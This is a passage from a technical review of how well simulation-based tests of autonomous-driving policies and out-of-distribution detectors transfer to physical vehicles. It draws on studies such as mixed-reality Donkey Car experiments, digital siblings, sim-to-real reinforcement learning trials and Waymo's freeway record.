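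Both simulators ranked the four policies in the same order by collisions and road departures. The paper overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world. Three of the policies differ only in how many cameras they use, and any reasonable simulator should rank policies with more cameras above those with fewer. The comparison also leaves out incidents more than four metres from the recorded path, where the two simulators' images differ most.

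A text prompt can change the weather or time of day in OmniDreams, but the paper shows these edits only as example pictures. The 501-scene comparison therefore does not show whether policies respond to generated snow as they would to real snow. Unfamiliar objects required retraining the model. When the developers painted an unusual animal into the first frame, artefacts often followed because the map that guides the generator did not include the animal. They retrained the model with some moving objects missing from the map.

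*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) feeds generated views to the company's driving software in closed-loop tests, and shows seven-camera examples lasting up to 45 seconds. Long runs add a source of unfamiliarity unrelated to the weather. In OmniDreams, the Fréchet video distance from real driving rose from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268 in the last five. A detector that raises an alarm late in such a run may be responding to the generator's accumulated errors.

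## How often simulated failures recur on a physical vehicle

A simulated test can mislead in two ways. It gives false confidence when a driving system passes in simulation but would fail on a physical vehicle, and a false alarm when the system fails in simulation but would pass on the vehicle. This kind of false alarm differs from a detector's false alarm on a familiar frame. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that false confidence can leave physical failures undetected, while false alarms lead engineers to look for defects that exist only in the simulator.

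Both errors come from the reality gap, which has three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and physical sensor data. For example, a simulated camera image may lack glare or noise. The actuation gap is the difference in how the simulated and physical cars respond to the same steering, throttle and brake commands. Either can cause a behaviour gap, in which the same driving system takes a different path or makes a different mistake on the physical car than in simulation.

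### Replacing simulated parts with physical ones

Testers can find out which part of the gap matters by replacing the simulator piece by piece. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small Donkey Car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the same car. They ran the same driving software in four kinds of test:

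| Test | Sensor data | Car's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation (software-in-the-loop) | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | simulated | physical |
| Mixed reality | physical, with simulated objects added | physical |
| Physical test | physical | physical |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the physical car moves around a room but receives its images from the simulator:

1. Motion-capture cameras measure the car's position 100 times a second.
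2. The simulator moves its virtual car to the same position and renders the view from there.
3. The driving software chooses a command from the rendered view.
4. The physical car carries out the command, and the cycle repeats.

Mixed reality changes the second step so that the simulator renders only the added objects, such as obstacles, and pastes them over the live camera image. For the depth sensor, it compares the physical and virtual distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, so a virtual box hides the wall behind it. Because the obstacles are virtual, the car can hit them without damage.

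Vehicle-in-the-loop testing also works with a full-size car. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, put a Toyota RAV4 on rollers that simulate road resistance and let the front wheels steer. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system with a learned vision model, received CARLA images of clear weather, night, rain with fog, or sun glare. It had to follow or stop behind another vehicle. The Toyota's wheel speeds and steering angle updated the virtual car's position every 10 milliseconds.

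As in CARLA itself, the rain changes only the images, not the tires' grip. Beck and colleagues compared the Toyota on its rollers with a purely simulated car. This measures how much realism the physical car adds, but not whether the same failures would happen on a road.

### Two driving systems on three courses

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared all four kinds of test on two driving systems. One was DAVE-2, an end-to-end driver trained by imitation on 50 laps of physical driving around obstacles in a robotics laboratory. Simulated images were therefore out-of-distribution for it, unlike physical camera images of that laboratory. The other was a modular driver with no learned policy. It grouped the depth sensor's points into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed the path with conventional controllers.

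The easy course had two obstacles on straight sections of a laboratory track. The hard course used the same track but put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in an unfamiliar room with a different floor colour, narrower lane markings, no centre line and a more cluttered background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table shows failures out of total runs.

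| Driver and course | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not run | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, hard | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not run | 0/3 | 0/3 |

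Pure simulation agreed with the physical test only where neither produced a failure. None of its five failures recurred on the physical car, and it missed all seven physical failures. It gave a false alarm for the end-to-end driver on the hard course, and it missed failures by the same driver in the unfamiliar room and by the modular driver on the hard course.

### Tracing the failures to perception

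On the hard course, the end-to-end driver left the lane in every run that used simulated images, whether the car itself was simulated or physical. With physical images and virtual obstacles, it completed every run. The false alarm therefore came from the simulated images, not the simulated car's motion. Structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, was only 0.21 between simulated and physical views of the obstacles.

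In the unfamiliar room, the physical car left the lane in all three runs, after 37% of the course on average. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the driver passed in simulation because the simulator's static visuals didn't show the change of surroundings. They had copied the room's floor and lane markings into the simulator, but a camera in the room also records walls, furniture and changes in light.

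The modular driver's four physical failures on the hard course were two collisions and two lane departures. To find their cause, the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the path planner the true obstacle positions. The physical and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs, and the largest gap between matching points on their paths fell from an average of 1.37 metres to 0.25. The planner and controllers could evidently handle the course with correct obstacle positions, so the failures came from perception. The problem had not appeared in simulation because the simulated depth data was cleaner than the physical sensor's.

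This test isn't possible with the end-to-end driver, because a single network turns images into commands and has no separate input for obstacle positions. The nearest substitute is switching between vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed reality.

Mixed reality matched the physical tests best because it kept the physical car and almost all of the physical sensor data. The researchers measured path differences with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest rope that could connect two people throughout if each walked one of the paths without turning back. For the end-to-end driver on the hard course, the distance from the physical path was 3.25 metres in pure simulation, 3.55 in the vehicle-in-the-loop test and 0.30 in mixed reality.

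The match was less exact for the modular driver. Its mixed-reality path differed from its physical one by 0.84 metres, and it completed 13 percentage points more of the course on average in mixed reality than in the physical test, although it failed equally often in both. Virtual obstacles were less accurate towards the edge of the camera's view. Their overlap with the physical obstacles, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for a single obstacle 120 centimetres ahead but 0.29 for a pair at 160 centimetres. A mixed-reality test could therefore be misleading when the hazard approaches from the side.

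### Why the actuation gap mattered less

The simulated car's motion was far from accurate. With the same steering commands, the physical car turned left with a radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller. For right turns, the radii differed by only 0.16 metres. The physical car steered asymmetrically, and the digital twin did not reproduce this.

The throttle results are hard to interpret because the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further than the physical one but at a 70% lower average speed, although every trial applied the throttle for three seconds. Using the physical car in the loop removed the error in turning radius, as one would expect. However, braking distance differed from the physical test by 5 centimetres in the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, compared with 2 centimetres in pure simulation.

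These errors probably caused few failures because both drivers kept correcting their course. If the car turns too sharply, the next image or position measurement shows the error, and the driver steers back. Such corrections work only while the tyres have grip to spare, as they usually do on an indoor floor at speeds below about one metre per second. For a full-size car braking on ice, the actuation gap could easily matter more than the perception gap.

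### How far the 2025 results extend

The strength of the evidence varies across the three mismatches. If the end-to-end driver's failure rate on the hard course had been the same in both settings, chance would produce a split as uneven as 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 less than 1% of the time. The corresponding probability is about 8% for the modular driver's split of 0 of 8 and 4 of 8, and 10% for the unfamiliar room. The test with true obstacle positions strengthens the modular result because it identifies a cause.

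The identical failure counts in mixed reality and on the physical car are partly luck. Four failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%. Even if both true rates were one half, two sets of eight runs would have the same number of failures only about one time in five. The researchers also repeated each physical test until at least four runs had succeeded, so the number of runs depended on the results.

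The study used only three courses, all indoors and without traffic, and more repetitions would not make up for that. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that a model car may not reproduce a full-size vehicle's suspension or mass distribution, and that their simulator's limited realism may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, of different magnitudes, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, but did not test this.

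### *Mind the Gap!*

An earlier comparison, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), covered many more conditions but ran only one lap in each. It used a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car and its digital twin on an 11-metre indoor track without obstacles. The study used imitation learning to train two versions of each of three lane-keeping networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), one on simulated laps and one on physical laps. Every version drove 50 normal laps without leaving the track.

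The researchers then corrupted the camera images with 19 effects, including blur, noise and artificial fog, at five intensities each. This gave 285 pairs of simulated and physical laps. They scored each lap from 0, for no failure, to 15, for permanently leaving the track in the first sector. The score was the same in both settings for 165 pairs (58%), worse on the physical car for 76 and worse in simulation for 44.

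Scores can differ even when both cars fail, so 58% understates the agreement on whether a lap failed at all. The published counts imply roughly this division:

| | Physical car passed | Physical car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passed | 61 | 25 |
| Simulated car failed | about 18 | about 180 |

The top row comes directly from the paper, and the bottom row is calculated from its totals, which differ by a few laps between tables. About nine in ten simulated failures recurred on the physical car, but the car also failed in 29% of the cases that passed in simulation.

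The high recurrence rate depends on how harsh the corruptions were. With weather effects, the car failed on 56 of 60 laps in simulation and 53 of 60 on the physical track, which left little room for the results to differ. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation gave a more informative comparison, with failures on 27 of 45 simulated laps and 38 of 45 physical ones.

A program added the same digital effects to the images in both settings, so the physical car never drove in real fog. The two settings also used differently trained networks, so a mismatch could come from the training data as well as from the reality gap. The 2025 study avoided this problem by running the same drivers in all four kinds of test.

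Adversarial changes gave the opposite result. Stocco and colleagues computed a faint pattern for each network and added it to the images to push the steering one way. In 36 pairs of laps, the outcome was never worse on the physical car, and in 16 it was worse in simulation. Chauffeur failed 8 of 12 attacked laps in simulation and none on the physical car. The researchers conclude that testers can reliably study such attacks in simulation alone. That is a broad conclusion from one type of attack on one model car. False alarms in simulation could also lead engineers to waste effort defending against attacks that would not work.

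Comparing only open-loop predictions would have missed much of the gap between simulation and the physical car. In normal driving, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but the physical car followed a less smooth path. Stocco and colleagues suggest that image noise and the delay between a command and the car's mechanical response may explain this.

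The study also used uncertainty in simulation to choose which physical tests to run. It measured how much the steering output varied under Monte Carlo dropout for the 86 corrupted laps that passed in simulation, and selected those with above-median uncertainty. Running only the selected laps on the physical vehicle would have skipped 44 laps and still found 21 of the 25 hidden failures. All four missed failures were severe, out of 21 severe failures in total. The paper reports a saving of about 13 hours, but 44 laps at its stated five minutes each take less than four hours.

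### Digital siblings

If a single simulator can mislead, agreement between two might be more reliable. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested this idea with BeamNG and Udacity, two general-purpose simulators with different physics engines, which they call digital siblings. The method has four steps:

1. A search program generates roads in each simulator, favouring those on which the car comes close to leaving its lane.
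2. The car drives every road in both simulators.
3. The program groups roads that have the same number of bends and similar curvature, and calculates the share of failures in each simulator, p₁ and p₂.
4. It multiplies them, so the combined score for a group is p₁ × p₂.

The score is the product of the failure rates in the two simulators, so it is 0 if the car fails on every road of a group in Udacity and on none in BeamNG. The score is useful for ranking roads but is not a realistic failure rate, because if both simulators correctly gave a rate of 50%, the score would be only 25%.

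The researchers compared these scores with failures in the Donkey Car's digital twin, again using DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. The networks learned by imitating a conventional controller. One version of each used ordinary simulator images, and another used images that CycleGAN had translated to look real. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for predicting which groups of roads contained a failure in the twin. Random guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

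| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, simulated | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| DAVE-2, translated | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, translated | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The combined score was the best predictor in four of the six cases, but it beat the better simulator by only 0.015 to 0.055. It beat the worse simulator by up to 0.196. Its main benefit is therefore to protect testers from picking the worse simulator when they have no physical car to check the simulators against.

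Counting a failure only when both simulators agree reduces false alarms, but it can increase false confidence, because the rule discards a crash if only one simulator reproduces the condition that causes it. Biagiola and colleagues chose this rule to save limited time for physical testing. For a safety argument, investigating any failure that either simulator finds would often be more cautious.

The experiment also predicted failures in a third simulator, not on a physical car. In the 2025 study, a digital twin of the same kind of car missed every physical failure, so agreement with the twin is weak evidence about the physical car.

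### What would support a claim of transfer

A mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure several parts of the reality gap in the same study. They searched 4,195 publications and analysed 235 studies that measured or reduced the gap in tests of driving systems. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle dynamics, and 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 reported measures from at least two of these four categories, nine from at least three, and three from all four.

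A study that reports only image similarity cannot show whether a more realistic image changes the steering, or whether the changed steering prevents a crash. Even with several measures, researchers still have to test whether one difference causes the next. They did this with the modular driver by changing one input, giving it the true obstacle positions, and counting the failures again.

To support a claim that simulated results transfer, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend testing the same driving system in matching simulated and physical scenarios, with the same pass criterion. The results should cover all four combinations of simulated and physical pass or fail, with routine scenarios reported separately from those near the limit. An overall agreement rate can hide the dangerous errors. If the car passes 95 of 100 scenarios easily in both settings but fails the other five only in the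 physical tests, the two settings still agree 95% of the time.

Ruling out false confidence takes many physical runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the scenarios that pass in simulation would fail on the vehicle, a tester would have to draw about 300 of them at random, run each on the vehicle and see no failures. The result would apply only to scenarios drawn in the same way. Scenarios that a search program picked for their difficulty could not be used for this test, because they are not a random sample.

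Existing assessment schemes call for part of this evidence. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual and physical tests, and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, the European vehicle safety programme, combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that passing its procedure does not establish that perception is robust, because the procedure permits idealised perception. In the 2025 study, the modular driver completed every run on the hard course when given perfect obstacle positions, but failed half its runs there when using its own sensor.

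Physical tests on a model car do not by themselves show that results transfer to a full-size vehicle. Researchers also have few paired results to reuse, because 80% of the mapped studies reported no public code, data or other material. A retrained policy, a new camera or an updated simulator may change which simulated results hold on the vehicle, and developers then need new paired runs for the affected claims.

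## How policies and detectors from simulation fare on real vehicles

Matched tests check a simulator's predictions one scenario at a time. Training a policy in simulation and then having it drive a real vehicle is a harder test. Delavari and colleagues report that the great majority of deep RL driving studies were conducted only in simulation. Most of the physical trials are short, and most rely on varying the simulation, translating between simulated and real images, or replacing images with a simplified map.

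### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings at random during training. It can vary colours, textures and lighting, or physical properties such as mass, tyre grip and steering delay. If these vary widely enough, the real vehicle should behave like one more variation.

*DriveZero* (2026) describes an RL policy trained this way in scenes from driving logs. The policy receives the positions of other road users, a local map and goal points instead of camera images. Some of its training inputs contained the errors of a real car's perception system. The developers ran the policy on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road.

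Randomisation does not by itself keep a safety constraint intact. As with the mix of clear and foggy trips, the average cost over all the simulators can meet the limit although one of them exceeds it, and the real car may resemble that one. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, show how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

C_real ≤ C_sim + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D.

C_sim is the average cost over the randomised simulators, and D is the average distance between the next states in simulation and in reality. L measures how sharply the future cost changes with the state, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and L is 1, a mismatch D of 0.001 allows an extra cost of up to 0.099.

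Nobody can measure D before driving the real vehicle, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators in its place. At each training step, it tries the chosen action in several simulators with different settings and adds a multiple of the variance in their predicted next states to the cost.

Suppose three simulators have friction coefficients of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the car brakes as hard as it can, their predicted speeds differ by up to 0.39 metres per second after a tenth of a second, so the action receives a penalty. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², all three predict the same speed and there is no penalty. The policy therefore learns to favour actions whose results do not depend on the unknown grip. But on ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car cannot brake even at 2 m/s², although all three simulators predict that it can.

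As and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps the real cost within the limit if the mismatch between simulation and reality is bounded. Their method met its constraints on two physical robot platforms, where ordinary randomisation was less safe. They did not test it on cars in traffic.

### Wayve's shared code for simulated and real images

In 2018, the British company Wayve moved a steering policy from simulation to a real car without any recordings of real steering. The policy learned by imitation, not RL. For *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues collected about 60,000 simulated frames labelled with an automatic expert's steering and about 58,000 real frames without steering labels.

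As in UNIT, two encoders map simulated and real images to a shared code. A controller learns to steer from this code using only the simulated examples. The steering error also helps train the encoders, so they keep the features that matter for driving. When the encoders were trained without the steering error, the controller's error on real images rose by about half. On the road, the car encodes each camera frame and gives the code to the same controller.

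The test road was a private single lane, 250 metres long, with no other traffic. The car drove 3 kilometres at 10 km/h without an intervention. The unlabelled training images came from the same road, so the trial does not show how the policy would handle unfamiliar scenery.

The table compares this policy with simpler methods. The steering error comes from an open-loop test on real recordings, on a scale where full lock is 1. Eight ranges of steering angle count equally towards the error, so straight driving does not dominate.

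| Method | Steering error | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 0.093 | 23 m |
| Simulation policy, unchanged | 0.272 | 9 m |
| Real images translated to look simulated | 0.234 | 10 m |
| Training images translated to look real | 0.045 | 28 m |
| Features aligned without translation | 0.071 | 15 m |
| Shared code | 0.087 | none in 3 km |

The policy with the lowest steering error needed help every 28 metres, barely less often than a car that never steered. The distances for the five weaker methods are rough because each drove only one lap.

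Wayve also tested its policy on quiet side streets in Cambridge, in sun, cloud and rain. The car generally followed its lane when the image translation was correct. When the translator rendered a parked car as footpath, the safety driver had to intervene.

### Giving the policy a map instead of an image

Developers can avoid image translation by training the policy on an intermediate input, such as a map that labels the ground as road, grass or obstacle. On the vehicle, a separate perception network produces this map.

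*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) trains an RL policy with PPO on random maps seen from above. Each map cell is drivable, partly drivable (such as tall grass), blocked or unknown. The simulator renders no images and moves the car with a simple steering model. Penalties in the reward discourage collisions and unsafe speeds, but the method sets no separate cost limit.

On the road, a network builds the same kind of map from cameras and lidar. The policy drives a virtual car, and conventional controllers make the real one follow it. When the policy controlled the real vehicle directly, the vehicle sometimes oscillated. In one run, it failed to take the first curve and stopped in front of an obstacle.

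Two full-size vehicles each attempted three laps of a 3-kilometre test track with hairpin bends, barriers and stretches of grass and gravel. They reached 33.6 km/h and together covered 17.3 kilometres without human intervention. The policy had not trained with moving traffic. Even if interventions were independent, this distance would be too short to rule out an average of one every 6 kilometres.

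The second vehicle stopped on its last lap, in rain and fading light, at a gap it had driven through on the previous lap. The perception network had marked too much of the gap as blocked. The policy's input doesn't include rain, but the network that produces this input must still work in rain. The opposite error, marking an obstacle as drivable, would be more dangerous than an unnecessary stop.

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to move an RL policy from CARLA to a full-size Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. A pretrained network labels the pixels in images from a single front camera, and a geometric projection turns the labels into a top-down map. About half an hour of calibration matches the policy's commands to the van. The policy's training used no real driving data.

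The van had to follow another vehicle, avoid an obstacle or obey a stop sign. It succeeded in 15 to 18 of 20 trials in each scenario. All the trials took place at one site on one day, so they provide little evidence of how the van would perform on other roads or in other weather.

### Comparing imitation with RL on a real road

These trials show that an RL policy can drive a real vehicle, but not whether RL drives better than imitation. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared two versions of ReCogDrive, a driving policy that plans from camera images. One was trained only by imitation. The other was trained further with RL, using its score in the simulator NAVSIM as the reward, which raised that score from 0.861 to 0.904.

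Each version drove a full-size electric van six times along a 144-metre route with a left curve, at no more than 4 metres per second. The drives were paired and in random order, and the safety driver did not know which version was driving. Both versions planned paths that cut toward the inner kerb, and the safety driver stopped every drive between 30 and 57 metres from the start.

The RL version went further in all six pairs, averaging 51.6 metres, compared with 41.2 for the imitation version. If the two were equally good, the RL version would win all six pairs only about 1.6% of the time. The RL version was therefore better on the van as well as in simulation, but neither version got round the curve, despite their high scores in simulation. Neither had trained on data from this van, which probably contributed to the failures. On a straight 60-metre route, each version completed all three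 of its drives.

RL training can also take place on the vehicle itself. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a person supervised an untrained RL policy on a real road and took over when necessary. Takeovers were frequent during the first 10,000 steps and increased again at about 50,000, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed its route without help and could also drive a second route. The person in effect served as a shield, letting the policy make mistakes during training but interrupting some of them.

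Longer drives on public roads give a better idea of how often people have to intervene. The learned policy in *EponaX* (2026) drove about 240 kilometres on four routes in Shanghai, including at night, in rain and on highways, and drivers intervened 64 times. About 80% of the interventions concerned rules and navigation, such as traffic lights or the wrong lane, and 12 concerned safety. The overall rate was about 5 safety interventions per 100 kilometres, but it was 10.3 on one route and about 3.4 on each of the others, so an intervention rate is hard to interpret without a description of the roads. These totals also describe a complete driving system and do not isolate the effect of RL.

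Driving policies trained in simulation have already reached consumers. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a steering policy for openpilot, a driver-assistance system. The policy was trained in simulators built from recordings of human driving. Those recordings also supplied the correct actions, so the training is closer to imitation learning than to RL.

### An OOD detector on a small robot

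Detectors have been tested on real vehicles less often than policies. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, tested one on a Duckiebot, a small, low-cost robot car for teaching and research. The detector scored camera images using the latent codes of a variational autoencoder, and the researchers counted any image with an obstacle in the lane as OOD. When the detector raised an alarm, the robot's wheels stopped.

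The robot followed a lane towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away. In 40 runs with four kinds of obstacle, it stopped in time 35 times (87.5%). The median gap to the obstacle was 14.5 centimetres. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 73% to 96%.

Before each of the five collisions, the camera captured an image that scored above the threshold, but the score came too late. The detector ran on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ and typically took 0.54 seconds per image, while the camera delivered 30 images a second. The last two scores before each collision took 0.62 to 1.33 seconds each. The operating system did not guarantee that a computation would finish on time.

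The success rate also does not account for false alarms. Yuhas and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of normal scores, so about one in five images of a clear lane would raise an alarm. At one score every 0.54 seconds, the robot would stop needlessly every 2.7 seconds on average. Every run had an obstacle ahead, so the experiment could not measure how often the robot would stop on an empty track. A higher threshold would reduce needless stops but also make the robot brake later.

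The experiment tested a detector with a working fallback, but it did not test transfer from simulation. The researchers first trained the detector on photographs of real streets, then used half of 1,240 images from the test track for further training and the other half for calibration. The lane follower was a conventional program, so the tests with obstacles did not evaluate a learned policy either.

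### Why a threshold from simulation may not work on the road

An engineer could test transfer directly by setting a detector's threshold on rendered images of normal driving, then counting its alarms on real recordings of normal driving. Published tests of this kind seem to be rare.

In the earlier example from SelfOracle, the mean reconstruction error was about 0.038, and a threshold of 0.065 gave a false alarm rate of 1%. Real images contain sensor noise, reflections and fine textures that rendered images may lack, and an autoencoder trained on rendered images may reproduce them badly. If these details doubled every error, about 70% of normal frames would exceed the threshold. Averaging over several frames would not help, because the error would be higher in nearly all of them. Visually simple real scenes could instead lower the error, and the detector would then miss outliers.

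Perception networks can also lose accuracy when moved from real images to simulated ones. In *RALAD*, Zuo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three networks trained to map vehicles from real photographs. The overlap between the predicted and true maps was 30–39% on real photographs and 25–31% on CARLA images. Differences in road layout and traffic may explain part of the drop. Fine-tuning the last stage of each network on a blend of real and simulated features raised the overlap on CARLA images to 34–42% and changed the results on real photographs by less than half a percentage point.

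An engineer can correct a detector's false alarm rate by scoring real frames from many normal drives and using those scores to set a new threshold. In the SelfOracle example, the new threshold for a 1% false alarm rate would be about 0.13.

A foggy image with an error of 0.09 would have raised an alarm at the old threshold but not at the new one. Recalibration can therefore restore the false alarm rate while making the detector miss more outliers. Measuring the miss rate requires real outliers, and rendered fog cannot fully replace them because its scores may differ from those of real fog.

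### Learning from disengagements

Real drives can also supply cases for further training. When a safety driver takes over from an automated car, engineers call it a disengagement. Some disengagements follow a mistake by the policy, while others are merely precautionary. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, use OOD detection to choose the cases worth training on:

1. A network learns from the RL policy's past driving how other road users usually move.
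2. For each road user in a recorded disengagement, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead.
3. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under this prediction, the behaviour counts as OOD.
4. The program works back from the takeover to find when the OOD behaviour began. If it finds none, it discards the case.
5. Otherwise, it rebuilds the scene in CARLA and trains the RL policy on variations of it.

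For example, a pedestrian who would usually wait may speed up and cross. Training then starts from that moment instead of from the takeover, when it may already be too late to avoid a collision.

Zhou and colleagues examined 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou and reconstructed 200 dangerous cases, 100 in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cuts in. They trained on fewer than 5% of the cases.

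| Training method | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random starting moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Start of OOD behaviour | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

The advantage over a random starting moment suggests that finding the unusual behaviour helps. In 18% of the crossing cases, the car got stuck, neither passing nor colliding, so the new policy was still too cautious.

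The researchers tested the filter on 2,400 frames of normal driving as a stand-in for unnecessary takeovers. The program correctly found no OOD behaviour in 92.5% of them. It deliberately ignores failures outside the driving policy, such as debris that the perception system misses. Such failures may be just as dangerous, so engineers would need another way to find them.

The disengagements happened on real roads, but the RL policy trained and drove only in CARLA. The experiment therefore shows how road data can guide further training, but not that the updated policy would need fewer takeovers on the road.

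### What Waymo's record measures

Deployed robotaxis provide far more driving data than any of these trials. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A video had also shown one car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also paused freeway rides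 in other states. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The crash analysis and the restriction are consistent. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. A fleet can also have a low average crash rate while behaving poorly in a situation that makes up a tiny share of its miles.

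The public record does not establish that the incidents were examples of distribution shift, although they look like it. Waymo's training data may have included many construction zones, and the cars may have recognised the closures but planned badly. It is also unclear whether a monitor raised an alarm or a fallback responded.

Waymo's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, software, operating rules and choice of roads. Companies rarely disclose how much safe RL or OOD detection contributes to such results. Showing that a detector reduced crashes would require a log of its alarms and missed hazards, along with evidence of what the car would have done without it.
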